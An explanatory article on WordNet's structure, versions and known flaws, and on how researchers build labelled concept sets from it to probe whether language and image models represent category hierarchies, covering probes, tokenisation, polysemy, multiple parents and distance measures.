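# WordNet as a source of labelled concept hierarchies for probing neural network representations

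## What is WordNet, and how is it used to test a network's representations?

WordNet is a large database of English words and their meanings. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building it by hand in 1985, under the psychologist George A. Miller. It groups words that share a meaning into one entry and links that entry to others, chiefly the entry for a more general concept. For example, dog links to canine, canine to carnivore, and so on up to animal and beyond. For decades programmers have used WordNet to measure how close two words are in meaning, or to work out which meaning a word has in a text. Researchers also use it as a reference for testing what neural networks have learned. A network that learns from text or pictures turns each word or image into a list of numbers, and nobody programs into it that a dog is a mammal. By comparing those numbers with WordNet,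 researchers can find out whether the network has learned something like WordNet's hierarchy.

The idea behind WordNet came from psychology. Around 1970 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people store concepts in a hierarchy and keep each fact at the most general level where it holds. "Has skin" would be stored with animal, so a person would have to go from canary up to animal to retrieve it. People did take longer to confirm that canaries have skin than that canaries can sing. But the experiments covered only a small number of concepts. Miller's team wanted to know whether the bulk of English vocabulary would fit into such a structure, and it more or less did. The psychological theory has since drawn criticism. WordNet is now a very large record of how lexicographers sort English words, and is no longer meant as a model of human memory.

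### Words, senses and synsets

Ordinary dictionaries suit human readers better than programs. *WordNet* (Miller, 1995) uses a stricter definition of a word, as a form (a string of characters) paired with a sense. One form can have several senses, and several forms can share one sense. Miller's example is "leaf", which can mean the organ of a plant, a sheet of paper, or the hinged flap of a table. It shares the first sense with "foliage" and the second with "folio".

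WordNet is made up of synsets, which are sets of words that share one sense. Most experimenters access them through NLTK, a free Python library for language processing, which names each synset with a word, a part of speech and a number. In NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, the household pet is dog.n.01. This synset has three lemmas, or dictionary forms ("dog", "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris"), a short definition called a gloss, and an example sentence ("the dog barked all night"). Looking up "dog" returns eight synsets, seven for nouns and one for a verb. The other nouns include a sausage (frank.n.02), a scoundrel (cad.n.01) and a metal support for firewood (andiron.n.01).

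Most nouns in WordNet have only one sense. The exceptions, such as "dog", tend to be the short everyday words that an experimenter would most like to use.

### From dog to entity

The link that matters most here is "is a kind of". If every X is a kind of Y, then Y is a hypernym of X and X is a hyponym of Y. Starting at dog.n.01 and always taking the more general concept, the chain runs:

dog → canine → carnivore → placental → mammal → vertebrate → chordate → animal → organism → living thing → whole → object → physical entity → entity

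The relation is transitive, so all thirteen concepts above dog are true of every dog. Some are ordinary words, some are zoological terms, and others, such as "whole", are there because the lexicographers needed concepts to connect the upper levels of the hierarchy. Following the relation upward from any noun synset eventually leads to entity.

Dog also has a second parent. Wn, another Python library for such databases, prints two routes from dog to the top, one through canine and one through domestic animal. The first reaches entity in thirteen links and the second in eight, because domestic animal sits directly under animal, so dog's depth depends on which route is counted. Miller wrote that a synset usually has only one hypernym, which gives the nouns their tree-like shape. Strictly, though, the noun hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph, meaning that it has no loops but an item may have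 more than one parent.

The graph supplies distances as well as labels. The most specific concept that covers both dog and cat is carnivore, which is two links above each, so the shortest path from dog to cat has four links. NLTK turns this into a similarity score by dividing 1 by the number of links plus 1, which gives 0.2. Another common score, the Wu-Palmer similarity, doubles the depth of the shared ancestor and divides by the sum of the two concepts' depths. Counting entity as level 1, carnivore is at level 12 and dog and cat are both at level 14, so the score is 24/28, or about 0.86. Because the two formulas can give such different scores, anyone who compares a network with "WordNet distance" has to choose between them.

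### The rest of the database

WordNet's documentation distinguishes links between meanings from links between word forms. Hypernymy links meanings, as does the part-whole relation, which covers components (a wing of a bird), substances (the oxygen in water) and members (a tree in a forest). Antonymy links word forms, so the link between the opposites "good" and "bad" does not extend to every word that shares their senses. Verbs have their own hierarchy, in which the lower verb names a manner of doing the higher one, as mumbling is a way of talking. The verb hierarchy is rarely more than four levels deep, which is one reason most tests of hierarchy in networks use only nouns.

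WordNet also sorts its synsets into broad categories, about 25 for nouns and 15 for verbs. These began as the separate files in which lexicographers kept their entries for animals, artifacts, feelings and so on. Researchers now call the categories supersenses and use them as coarse labels when they don't need the full chain of broader concepts.

The distinction between classes and instances also affects any dataset of categories. A nuclear physicist is a kind of physicist, but Einstein is a particular physicist, and nothing can be a kind of Einstein. Early versions of WordNet mixed classes and instances. *Towards Building a WordNet Noun Ontology* (2006) explains that the lexicographers separated them because a reasonable hierarchy of classes should not present particular people and places as classes. WordNet now uses a separate kind of link to mark Einstein as an instance of physicist, and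 instances never have anything below them. Version 2.1, which the same paper describes, also put all nouns under the single top node *entity*.

### Size and versions

Experiments usually use version 3.0, from 2006. It has 117,659 synsets, of which 82,115 are nouns, according to openSUSE's *wnstats* manual page. The noun synsets contain 117,798 distinct strings, some with several senses, which gives 146,312 pairs of string and sense. McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond, who work on the successor project, count only one later release from Princeton, a 2011 maintenance update numbered 3.1. Princeton no longer develops WordNet.

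NLTK loads WordNet 3.0 unless the user requests 3.1, and the choice can change an experiment without anyone noticing. In version 3.0, restrain.v.01 is a general sense of "restrain", with "control" and "inhibit" among its hyponyms. In version 3.1, the same name refers to a much more physical sense, whose hyponyms include "fetter" and "tie down", and the general sense has moved to restrain.v.04. A list of synset names is therefore reliable only if it comes with a version number.

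The maintained successor is Open English Wordnet, an open-source project that started from Princeton's data and has published a new edition every year since 2019. The latest, the 2025 edition, came out on 31 December 2025. It moves proper nouns into a separate resource, Open English Namenet, which leaves 107,519 synsets. A "2025 plus" version restores a hand-checked selection of names, and by the count in Open English Wordnet's project notes that brings the total to 120,564, slightly more than the 117,791 in Princeton's 3.1. Other changes include a new hierarchy for verbs, introduced in the 2024 edition. Someone who repeats an old experiment on a new edition is therefore testing against a somewhat different hierarchy.

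### Vectors and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long. Each layer of the network then updates these vectors using the surrounding text. A token's vector at a given layer is the model's representation of that token at that layer. Image networks similarly produce a vector for each picture.

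Another set of vectors sits at the model's output. For every token y in its vocabulary the model has a fixed vector, the unembedding vector, written here as g(y). When the last layer has produced its final hidden state h, the score of y as the next token is the product h · g(y), which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

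P(y) = exp(h · g(y)) / sum over all tokens z of exp(h · g(z))

Unembedding vectors are convenient to compare with WordNet because each token has exactly one, whatever the context. However, if "dog" is a single token, its senses of pet, sausage and scoundrel all share one vector, while WordNet puts them in separate synsets.

To find out whether vectors carry a category, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that reads a label off a representation. Suppose the category is animal. The researcher collects words that WordNet places under animal.n.01 and a comparable set of words from elsewhere, looks up the network's vector x for each one, and sets some of the words aside. On the rest, the researcher fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

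p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

comes out close to 1 for animals and close to 0 for everything else. The network itself stays as it was; only w and b change. The result that counts is the probe's accuracy on the words set aside.

A probe's accuracy on its training words is weak evidence that the network represents a concept. A linear probe on vectors with d entries can split almost any set of d + 1 points into two groups in every possible way. With 4,096 entries, it can perfectly fit random labels for two thousand words. Testing on unseen words removes most of this problem. As a further control, the researcher shuffles the labels among the words, repeats the whole procedure, and compares the real result with the shuffled one. Shuffling does not rule out every other explanation, though. Animal words might differ from the others in length or frequency, and a probe that had picked up on frequency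 would still comfortably beat the shuffled version.

### Decoding, geometry and use

People often sum up a positive result by writing that a model "represents the hierarchy". This phrase can mean three different things, each of which requires different evidence.

A modest reading of a successful probing result is that the category is decodable, meaning that a probe can distinguish, for example, animals from non-animals among words outside its training set, and does so better than a suitable control. This shows that the vectors contain information about the category, but not how they are arranged overall. Separate probes for animal and mammal can also both succeed without any connection between the two.

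A claim about geometry goes further than one about decodability, because it requires the arrangement of the vectors to match the arrangement of the concepts. In WordNet, "dog" is four links from "cat", while "dog" and "hammer" share no category below "whole". The vector for "dog" should therefore lie nearer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "hammer", and the same pattern should hold across thousands of pairs. Other geometric claims concern directions, such as the angle between the direction for "animal" and the direction that separates mammals from other animals. Decodability does not guarantee any of this. Suppose word frequency accounts for nearly all the variation in the vectors, and a faint signal in one direction marks the animals. A probe would easily find the signal, but the distances between words would mostly reflect how common the words are.

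The claim that the model uses the hierarchy is a causal claim. A probe can detect a category in a network's representations even when no later step of the computation uses that information and the category has no effect on the output. To show use, a researcher has to intervene, for example by altering a word's representation along the supposed animal direction in the middle of the computation and checking whether the model's answers about that word change as the category predicts. Unembedding vectors are a slightly confusing case because they feed directly into the scores. Their arrangement affects which tokens become likely together, but this doesn't show whether the layers before them use the category "animal".

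### Why researchers chose WordNet

A test of hierarchy needs categories inside categories, with enough words at each level to train on some and test on others. A home-made list of animals and tools would do for a single category, but few resources offer nested categories across the whole vocabulary. In *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) used WordNet to predict which level of a hierarchy people find most natural ("apple", in the title's example). They chose it because it is deep, has a wide scope and is already used by many others, and these reasons also apply to tests of hierarchy. WordNet's licence, which the Open Source Initiative's *WordNet* (2025) reproduces, lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the database free of charge. ImageNet, the picture collection behind much of modern computer vision, took its categories from WordNet,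 so image researchers had the hierarchy available from the start.

The most important reason for using WordNet is that its labels do not come from the network under test. If researchers asked a language model to sort words into categories and then looked for those categories in its vectors, agreement would prove little, because the same model would have produced both. WordNet's lexicographers relied on existing dictionaries and their own judgement, and most of the links are older than any of today's networks. Open English Wordnet continues this policy by accepting automatically generated entries only if a person has validated them. WordNet may still have influenced the model, though, because it has been free to download for decades and parts of it may well have been in the training data. A fair number of WordNet's labels are also wrong.

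## How good is WordNet as a hierarchy of concepts?

WordNet is most reliable for nouns for concrete things, such as fruit, tools and animals. It is less reliable for concepts near the top of the noun hierarchy, roles such as "prey", and verbs. Mistakes in WordNet carry over to the labels used to train and test a probe. For example, if WordNet wrongly leaves a word out of a category, the researcher trains the probe on a false label and later marks a correct prediction as an error.

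WordNet's main strength is that each concept inherits the categories above it, so labels at different levels can't contradict each other, as separately written lists of mammals and animals easily could.

WordNet also covers many everyday things. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch ran experiments on how people categorise common objects, starting with nine hierarchies of ten concepts each. WordNet contains all of her concepts and many more in the same areas. Hollink and colleagues counted 157 synsets under hand_tool.n.01, 197 under edible_fruit.n.01 and 164 under musical_instrument.n.01, and the instrument hierarchy is seven levels deep.

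WordNet's separation of senses is most useful when there is text labelled with them. SemCor is a collection of 352 articles in which people have marked the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with their WordNet senses. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) takes its words from SemCor, which gives the sense of each occurrence, as a bare word list would not.

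### Types, roles and individuals

Some of the sharpest criticism came from ontologists, who design formal systems of categories for computers to reason with. In the early 2000s, a group of them checked the upper noun hierarchy of WordNet 1.6 against a strict reading of "is a kind of", in which whatever holds for a general concept must hold for everything below it. The hierarchy broke this rule in several ways.

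WordNet originally mixed particular people and places with classes. Under composer, for example, songwriter appeared alongside Bach and Beethoven. Version 2.1 fixed this by adding a separate link for instances. Miller and Hristea explain in *WordNet Nouns* that the team resisted the change at first because they had intended WordNet as a description of people's knowledge of words, not as an ontology.

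To repair the hierarchy, Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 synsets by hand and decided whether each was a class or an instance. *Towards Building a WordNet Noun Ontology* reports that they disagreed about 2,771 of them, or roughly 12%. Their kappa was 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of them thought that Tuscan was an instance of Italian and the Hong Kong dollar an instance of dollar, while the other considered both to be classes. They eventually kept languages and currencies as classes and marked 7,671 synsets as instances.

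The ontologists also objected to the mixing of types and roles. A thing belongs to its type for as long as it exists, as a person is always a person. It can gain or lose a role, as a person may be a student for a few years. Directly below animal, WordNet 1.6 had types such as chordate next to roles such as prey, captive, mate and work animal. Some of this mixture remains, since dog's second parent, domestic animal, is also a role. In places a role stood above a type. Person was a kind of organism but also a kind of causal agent, which is roughly anything that brings about an effect. Read strictly, this implies that a person who stopped causing effects would no longer be a person.

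Roles make poor labels for a probe, mainly because no lexicographer can list everything that might fill them. In WordNet 1.6, *subject*, in the sense of something an artist or photographer chooses to depict, had nothing below it, although almost anything can be one. A researcher who used the words outside such a category as negative examples would mislabel many of them. Open English Wordnet's *Downloads* page lists a corrected treatment of "role" words among the changes in the 2023 edition.

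The top level also had problems. Version 1.6 had nine separate top concepts. One of them, entity, had both anticipation and physical object directly below it. Another, abstraction, covered time and space as well as attribute and relation, which are really terms for describing concepts. Even with entity as the single top, the division of the highest levels is still largely a matter of choice. *Some Structural Tests for Wordnets, with Results* (Lohk, Orav and Võhandu) notes that the Dutch wordnet Cornetto has two top nouns, which translate as "something" and "nothing". It would be odd to fault a network for not reproducing one team's choice at these levels, so a test is better justified if it uses categories lower down.

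### Extra parents and uneven steps

Dog's second parent, domestic animal, is correct and informative, but it distorts comparisons with other animals. Through this parent, dog is two links below animal, while cat, which has only the zoological route, is seven links below. A test based on the shortest upward path would therefore wrongly penalize a network that treated dogs and cats as equally good examples of animals. Some researchers turn the graph into a tree by choosing one parent to keep for each concept and dropping the others.

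Richens (2008), in *Anomalies in the WordNet Verb Hierarchy*, searched version 3.0 for irregularities of this kind. Among the nouns he counted 2,364 "rings", where a synset has two parents that share an ancestor, or one parent is an ancestor of the other. Since the noun hierarchy has a single top, practically any noun with two parents forms a ring, so the figure mostly reflects how common extra parents are. It equals about 3% of the number of noun synsets, but more synsets are affected because everything below a ring inherits both routes, as every breed of dog does.

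Some rings are mistakes, such as when a synset links both to its parent and directly to its grandparent. The second link adds no information and shortens the measured distance. Lohk and colleagues suggest that this happens when a lexicographer adds a more precise link and forgets to remove the old one. Other rings are justified. Richens gives the example of "turn", as leaves do in autumn, which is both a gradual change and a change of colour. No program can reliably tell the two cases apart, so Lohk and colleagues leave the final decision to a lexicographer. They also found 11 small noun hierarchies in version 3.1 with no link upward, exceptions to the rule that every noun leads to entity. They attribute these to human error or unfinished work.

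Even where each concept has one parent, some links represent larger steps in meaning than others. Dog is four links below mammal because zoologists have names for the groups in between, while apple is directly below edible fruit. Few people would say that the first gap is four times as wide as the second. This is a problem for tests that try to predict the number of links between two concepts, but not for tests that only check whether one concept is above the other.

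### Fine senses, missing links and one language

WordNet often splits meanings more finely than a reader would. "Communicate", for example, has seven senses in version 3.0. Richens found one synset for eating something and another for simply eating, and saw a case for merging them. People who label text with WordNet senses regularly disagree about which one fits, so it would be unfair to expect a model to separate senses that trained readers confuse.

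Closely related senses can also be far apart in the hierarchy. The chicken in a farmyard is an animal and the chicken on a plate is a food, so the two senses are in distant branches. Many English words follow the same pattern. A vector for "chicken" that lay between the animals and the foods would reasonably summarize how people use the word, but it would match neither of WordNet's positions very well.

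Missing links are harder to notice than wrong ones. To train their probes, Cao and colleagues drew 500,000 random word pairs that no WordNet relation connects, as examples of unrelated words. They acknowledged that a few of these pairs might be related if WordNet lacked the link, but considered the chance minimal. That is reasonable for random pairs, because two random nouns are rarely related. The risk is greater when a researcher makes the test harder by choosing negative examples close in meaning to the category.

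WordNet also records English as its compilers knew it. When Miller and Hristea separated classes from instances, they agreed that the Mahabharata and the Bhagavadgita were instances of sacred texts, but they made the Bible a class because WordNet already listed the Vulgate, the King James and other versions below it. They conceded that the compilers may have known more about the Bible than about other sacred texts. WordNet also reflects attitudes. Open English Wordnet removed gendered language in its 2024 edition, and ImageNet had problems with the categories of people it took from WordNet. A model trained on many languages may also learn categories that English doesn't have, and a test against WordNet would miss them or count them as errors.

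### The verb hierarchy

WordNet's verb hierarchy is much worse than its noun hierarchy. McCrae (2025), in *Renovating the Verb Hierarchy of English Wordnet*, found that the verbs in version 3.0 form 540 separate groups when connected only by hierarchical links, so many pairs of verbs have no path between them. Richens counted 559 verbs with nothing above them, of which 225 also had nothing below them. He also found a loop in which two verb synsets are each listed as a kind of the other. A program that climbs the hierarchy without checking for loops will run forever if it reaches this one.

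Many of the existing links are wrong as well. Richens examined 76 links between verbs from categories that should not overlap, such as verbs of change and verbs of state, and judged 55 of them valid. Only 53 of the 152 synsets at the ends of these links were in the right category. He chose suspicious cases, so the error rate for verbs in general should be lower, but the result is a reason for caution when using verb supersenses as labels.

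McCrae found a similar problem with the verb "be", which has 138 verbs directly below it in version 3.1. For example, the gloss of "account for" begins with "be the reason", which may be why it was placed there. After reviewing these verbs, he left only one in place, "stand" as in "I stand corrected".

For the 2024 edition of Open English Wordnet, McCrae connected all verbs to eight top concepts, with "act" covering 93% of them. He then tested the old and new hierarchies on SimVerb-3500, which contains 3,500 verb pairs that people have rated for similarity. The share of pairs with no connection in the hierarchy fell from 34% to 2%, but the correlation between path-based similarity and the human ratings barely changed, from 0.487 to 0.473. McCrae attributes this partly to opposites, which the raters were told to score low. Still, filling the gaps in a hierarchy evidently does not guarantee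 that its distances will match people's sense of similarity.

### Chordates, fish and the basic level

Some of WordNet's categories are correct but rarely come to mind for most people. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) wanted to illustrate how a language model arranges mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects. But WordNet's subcategories under animal.n.01 include "chordate", "aquatic vertebrate" and "invertebrate", which made it difficult to collect words for the familiar groups. For these illustrations, the researchers had GPT-4 generate lists of animal and plant words and checked them by hand. They kept WordNet for their large-scale tests.

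Rosch's experiments help explain why "chordate" seems out of place. She found that hierarchies have one level, the basic level, at which people categorize things most quickly and accurately. People shown a picture of a golden delicious usually say "apple", and they confirm that something is a chair faster than that it is furniture. Categories also become informative at the basic level. People list many more properties for "car" than for "vehicle", but only a few more for "sports car" than for "car".

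WordNet does not mark the basic level, which can lie at different depths in different branches. Hollink and colleagues tried to predict which synsets are at that level. Two of them labelled all 518 synsets in the tool, fruit and instrument hierarchies as basic or not. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.73 overall, highest for fruit (0.78) and lowest for instruments (0.64). Berry was one of the harder cases. One annotator labelled it as basic, while the other chose strawberry and blackberry.

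They then trained a classifier on the 453 synsets they had agreed on. Its features included a synset's depth, the length of its gloss, the length of its words and how often those words occur in books. On held-out synsets from the same three hierarchies, the classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on basic and on non-basic concepts) was typically 0.84. Its kappa with the human labels was 0.66.

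The classifier did much worse in an unfamiliar domain, with kappa falling to between 0.27 and 0.40 when the researchers trained it on two hierarchies and tested it on the third. Much of the loss came from differences in scale, such as the longer glosses for instruments. Dividing each structural feature by its average within the hierarchy raised kappa to 0.74 for tools and 0.62 for fruit, but only to 0.37 for instruments. The labels were also the annotators' opinions, whereas Rosch had measured how people responded. So there is not yet a dependable way to mark the basic level throughout WordNet.

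This matters for tests on networks because people often write about dogs and apples but rarely about placentals, so a network that learns from their texts has far more training data for some levels of the hierarchy than for others. An average score over all of WordNet's levels mixes everyday categories with ones that only zoologists need, and a low average may be due more to the choice of categories than to the network.

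### What else could serve as the answer key?

Much larger hierarchies are available. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, used a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia to label individual neurons in an image network. Wikidata, the structured database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, is another candidate, and Open English Wordnet has included links to it for over 6,000 entries since 2021. These resources cover recent inventions, specialist topics and named things better than WordNet does. But their many contributors have different ideas of what a subclass is, so a researcher can't count on the same care at every link. The hierarchies don't depend on the network under test, but Wikipedia is standard training material for language models, so its categories may well be in their training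 data.

A biological taxonomy would group animals and plants by a single principle, common descent. But it covers only organisms, and its labels would be further from everyday language than WordNet's. For example, "fish" is not a complete group by descent, because some fish are more closely related to mammals than to other fish.

Similarity ratings do not depend on lexicographers' judgements. The MEN collection contains 3,000 word pairs that people rated online. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared these ratings with the overlap between the sets of neurons that respond to each concept, a method later named ExpertLens. Ratings are graded and reflect what people perceive. They are also somewhat noisy. Agreement between people on MEN corresponds to a correlation of 0.84, so a model is unlikely to score much higher. More importantly,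 a high rating for "dog" and "cat" does not show which category they share, or that "animal" is the more general word. Ratings can therefore test whether a network represents related concepts similarly, but not whether it has learned a hierarchy.

Fedzechkina and colleagues wrote their own lists to test for a hierarchy, with four concepts in each of ten domains, including animals, clothes, furniture and vehicles. For animals, they chose cat, dog, cheetah and horse. They decided against WordNet because they found many of its hierarchical relationships unintuitive, and they cited the ontologists' critique in support. The repairs in version 2.1 have made that critique partly out of date, but the objection to unintuitive categories still holds, as Park and colleagues' trouble with "chordate" shows.

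Hardly anyone would dispute the labels for forty familiar concepts. But each list has only two levels, so it can't show whether a network places mammal between dog and animal. Forty clear cases are also weak evidence about a whole vocabulary, and researchers who pick their own examples may unintentionally favour those most likely to work.

A language model can write much longer lists in seconds, at whatever level the researcher wants, but then the labels are no longer independent of language models. Park and colleagues used GPT-4's lists to study Gemma and LLaMA-3, so no model was tested on labels it had written, but models trained on similar text are likely to share associations. Checking the lists by hand catches wrong words more easily than missing ones, and the missing words are probably the less typical examples, which would also be harder to classify. Hand-written categories don't completely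 remove the dependence on language models either. Fedzechkina and colleagues used another language model, Mistral-7B, to write the sentences in which their concepts appeared.

A language model isn't necessarily a better source for the hierarchy than the lexicographers, either. When McCrae asked ChatGPT for more general verbs, it often gave synonyms instead, such as "merit" for "deserve". Today's models would probably do better, but their answers would be no more independent.

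## How is a set of labelled concepts built from WordNet?

To test whether a language model's vectors separate mammals from other things, a researcher needs a list of mammal words that fits the model's vocabulary. WordNet does not supply one, but it has a synset for mammal and hundreds more below it. The researcher chooses synsets, collects the words below them, matches those words to tokens, and adds plurals and other forms. The researcher also drops categories that are too small, decides how to handle synsets with more than one parent, chooses some non-mammals for comparison, and sets words aside for testing. Almost all of these steps can change which words count as mammals.

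Five recent studies built their sets of concepts in quite different ways. Park and colleagues built hundreds of nested categories, each containing all the words below one synset. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used supersenses because they needed only broad labels to follow a model's output vectors through training. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) used a single word for each concept and kept the links between concepts. Cao and colleagues labelled pairs of words instead, as did Diera and Scherp (2026) in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*. In their datasets, "dog" and "animal" might be a pair labelled "hypernym".

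### Choosing synsets and collecting words

Nouns are the best choice for testing hierarchy because WordNet's nouns form one deep hierarchy and its verbs do not. Cao and colleagues chose nouns because only nouns have all six of the WordNet relations they tested, including part and whole. Park and colleagues tested both nouns and verbs.

Diera and Scherp mixed nouns (66%), verbs (23%) and adjectives (11%) to match the proportions in WordNet. WordNet doesn't arrange adjectives by hypernymy, so two adjectives can be synonyms, antonyms or a random pair, but not hypernym and hyponym. This gives a probe an unintended clue, because it could rule out two of the five possible answers just by recognising adjectives.

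To collect the words for mammals, the researcher follows the hyponym links from mammal.n.01 all the way down and gathers the lemmas. NLTK's closure function follows the links. Starting from dog.n.01, it returns affenpinscher, Afghan hound, Airedale and the other breeds. It also discards loops, so the faulty pair of verbs that Richens found causes no problem. NLTK has a separate function for instances, such as particular people and places, so they stay out of the list unless the researcher asks for them. Wn offers similar functions and can load the newer Open English Wordnet.

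Dog and everything below it are below canine, mammal and animal, so the word "dog" appears in the lists for all of these. Park et al. made such a list for every noun and verb synset. He et al. used supersenses, which took less work because WordNet already assigns each synset to one. But supersenses have no levels, so they allow a test for animals but not for mammals among the animals.

### From words to tokens

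Park and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Nava and Wyart all worked with unembedding vectors, and a word has its own unembedding vector only if it is a single token. Gemma-2B, the main model in Park and colleagues' study, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Many words have one token that begins with a space and another that doesn't. Park and colleagues used only the tokens with a space because these begin a new word, whereas "cat" without the space could be part of "concatenate".

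He and colleagues, who studied the Pythia models, looked up five spellings of each lemma: lower case and capitalised, each with and without a space, and all capitals. They then removed lower-case tokens without a space, again to avoid fragments. Nava and Wyart kept one token per lemma and left out lemmas with spaces, hyphens or digits. They also required each word to occur in the English Wikipedia, their text collection. This left 17,566 noun lemmas, about 15% of the noun strings in WordNet.

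The remaining words are mostly everyday vocabulary, because a common word like "dog" is nearly always a single token and a rare one like "affenpinscher" almost certainly isn't. Cao and colleagues avoided losing the rarer words by taking each word's vector from the model's final layer as it processed a sentence, averaging the vectors when a word had several tokens. Diera and Scherp put both words of a pair into a short prompt, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the vectors of all its tokens.

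WordNet records dictionary forms, so it lists "dog" but not "dogs". A model's vocabulary may have separate tokens for "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs". Park and colleagues added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms to their lists, which makes a category larger without adding any new concepts. If every noun had all four forms, a category of fifty tokens would contain only about thirteen nouns. NLTK's Morphy function reduces "aardwolves" to "aardwolf" and "abaci" to "abacus", which helps identify tokens with the same lemma.

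### Words with several meanings

A crane can be a bird or a machine for lifting loads, and WordNet has a synset for each. Simply collecting the words under each concept therefore puts "crane" under both animal and artifact. But the token has only one unembedding vector. If "crane" usually meant the machine in the model's training text, this vector may not resemble those of other birds, but the researcher still trains the probe to classify it as an animal. If "crane" is in the test set instead, a probe that reasonably classifies it as a machine is marked wrong.

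"Dog" has the same problem. It can mean a sausage, a scoundrel or a support for firewood, so the token also ends up under food, person and artifact. Park and colleagues don't describe a filter for such words. They look for a direction along which all members of a category have roughly the same value, and ambiguous words make those values vary more.

He et al. assigned a lemma to a supersense only if at least 60% of its synsets belonged to that supersense. If each synset counts once, this rule removes "crane", whose senses fall into several supersenses. It also removes "dog", because only one of its eight synsets is an animal and the others, such as a support for firewood, count equally. Short, common words tend to have the most senses, so a rule like this can remove some of the clearest examples of a category.

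Nava and Wyart took account of how often people use each sense. WordNet includes counts from text that people have labelled with senses, and the score of a word for a given synset is

score = count of the word in that sense / count of the word in all its senses

Nava and Wyart used only nouns, but the verb "eat" can illustrate the scoring. NLTK lists counts of 61, 13 and 4 for its first three senses and zero for the other three, so the main sense scores 61/78, or 0.78. For each synset, Nava and Wyart chose the word with the highest score, using general word frequency to break ties. They removed synsets without a clear winner, leaving 11,735 synset-word pairs. They set no minimum score, however, so a word with another common meaning can still be chosen. Its vector then reflects both meanings, although it has only one place in the hierarchy.

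Cao and colleagues dealt with ambiguity most directly, by taking each word's vector from its sentence in SemCor, where the word is already labelled with its sense. They left out names, abbreviations and multiword expressions. They also left out the first word of every sentence, because a model that reads from left to right has no context for it. This left 68,228 occurrences of 8,159 noun lemmas.

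### Dropping small categories

A category needs enough words for researchers to estimate a vector with thousands of entries from some of them and test it on the rest. Park and colleagues required each category to have at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, including the added forms. A category of exactly 50 words left only 15 for testing. Of WordNet's 82,115 noun synsets, 593 met the 50-word minimum, as did 364 verb synsets.

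He and colleagues set a minimum of 20 tokens per supersense. WordNet has 45 supersenses, including a few for adjectives and adverbs, and 35 met the minimum. The ten that fell short included verbs of perception (16 tokens), verbs of emotion (12), nouns for shapes (9) and verbs for weather (1).

Removing small categories also changes the shape of the hierarchy. When a category had only one remaining subcategory, Park and colleagues merged the two. Vertebrate and placental are missing from the part of the hierarchy they show for animal, presumably because vertebrate was merged with chordate and placental with mammal. Carnivore is therefore three links below animal instead of five. Canine and dog are also missing, so "dog" is a word in several categories but not a category itself.

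Nava and Wyart removed every synset without an eligible word and attached its children to their nearest remaining ancestor. "Physical entity", for example, has no one-word name, so a concept directly below it would move up to "entity". They measured distances on this shortened tree.

Their theory applies to symmetrical trees, so they also needed symmetrical samples from WordNet. They looked for concepts with two subcategories, each of which had two subcategories of its own, and so on for three levels. Each sample had 15 words, and they drew up to 5,000 samples for each starting concept. To give every possible tree the same chance of being chosen, they counted how many complete trees each concept could produce and chose branches in proportion to those counts. Otherwise, trees from branches with few possible trees would have appeared too often.

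### Choosing between two parents

Dog has two parents in WordNet, canine and domestic animal. This causes no difficulty when a researcher is only collecting words, because the links down from mammal reach dog through canine, and those from domestic animal reach it directly. To build a tree, however, the researcher has to delete one of dog's parent links, because each concept in a tree can have only one parent.

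| Parent kept for dog | Links from dog up to animal | Links from dog to cat | Is dog under mammal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Domestic animal | 2 | 9 | No |
| Both, using the shorter route | 2 | 4 | Yes |

With domestic animal as the only parent, the path from dog to cat goes up two links to animal and then down seven. More seriously, dog is no longer under mammal, and neither is corgi, dalmatian or any other breed. If the researcher uses all words outside mammal as negative examples, the probe trains on data that labels "dog" a non-mammal. Keeping canine as the only parent does less damage, though it removes dogs from domestic animal.

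When a concept had more than one parent, Nava and Wyart kept the parent with the longest path to the top, breaking ties alphabetically. Canine is twelve links below entity and domestic animal only seven, so dog stays under canine and remains a mammal. The rule works well here because zoologists have named so many levels. In other branches, the deeper parent may not be the one people consider more important.

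Park and colleagues kept all parents when collecting words, so "dog" stayed in both categories. They needed a single parent only when comparing a category's vector with its parent's. For this they used "one of the parents" and did not say how they chose it. Cao and colleagues discarded the 5% of indirect pairs whose distance depended on the route, as it does for dog and animal. He and colleagues did not have to choose, since each synset has only one supersense.

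### Measuring distance

The distances in the table follow NLTK's definition, which is the smallest total number of links from two concepts up to an ancestor they share. A general graph program may ignore the direction of the links and find a different path. For example, cat is seven links from animal by NLTK's definition, but six if the path can go up from cat to carnivore, down to dog and up again through domestic animal. Park and colleagues used undirected distances, as did Nava and Wyart in one of their comparisons. Giving each concept only one parent removes such detours.

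Path length also gives every link the same weight, whether it is near the top or bottom of the hierarchy. Physical entity and abstraction are directly below entity, and canine and feline are directly below carnivore. Each pair is two links apart, so NLTK's path similarity is 1/3 for both, although canines and felines have far more in common.

The Wu-Palmer score corrects for this by using the depth of the shared ancestor. With entity as level 1, physical entity and abstraction are at level 2, and their score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.5. Canine and feline are at level 13 and carnivore is at level 12, so their score is 2 × 12 / (13 + 13), or 0.92. The choice of parent affects this score too. Dog and cat score 0.86 in the full graph, but if domestic animal is dog's only parent, the shared ancestor becomes animal and the score falls to 14/23, or 0.61.

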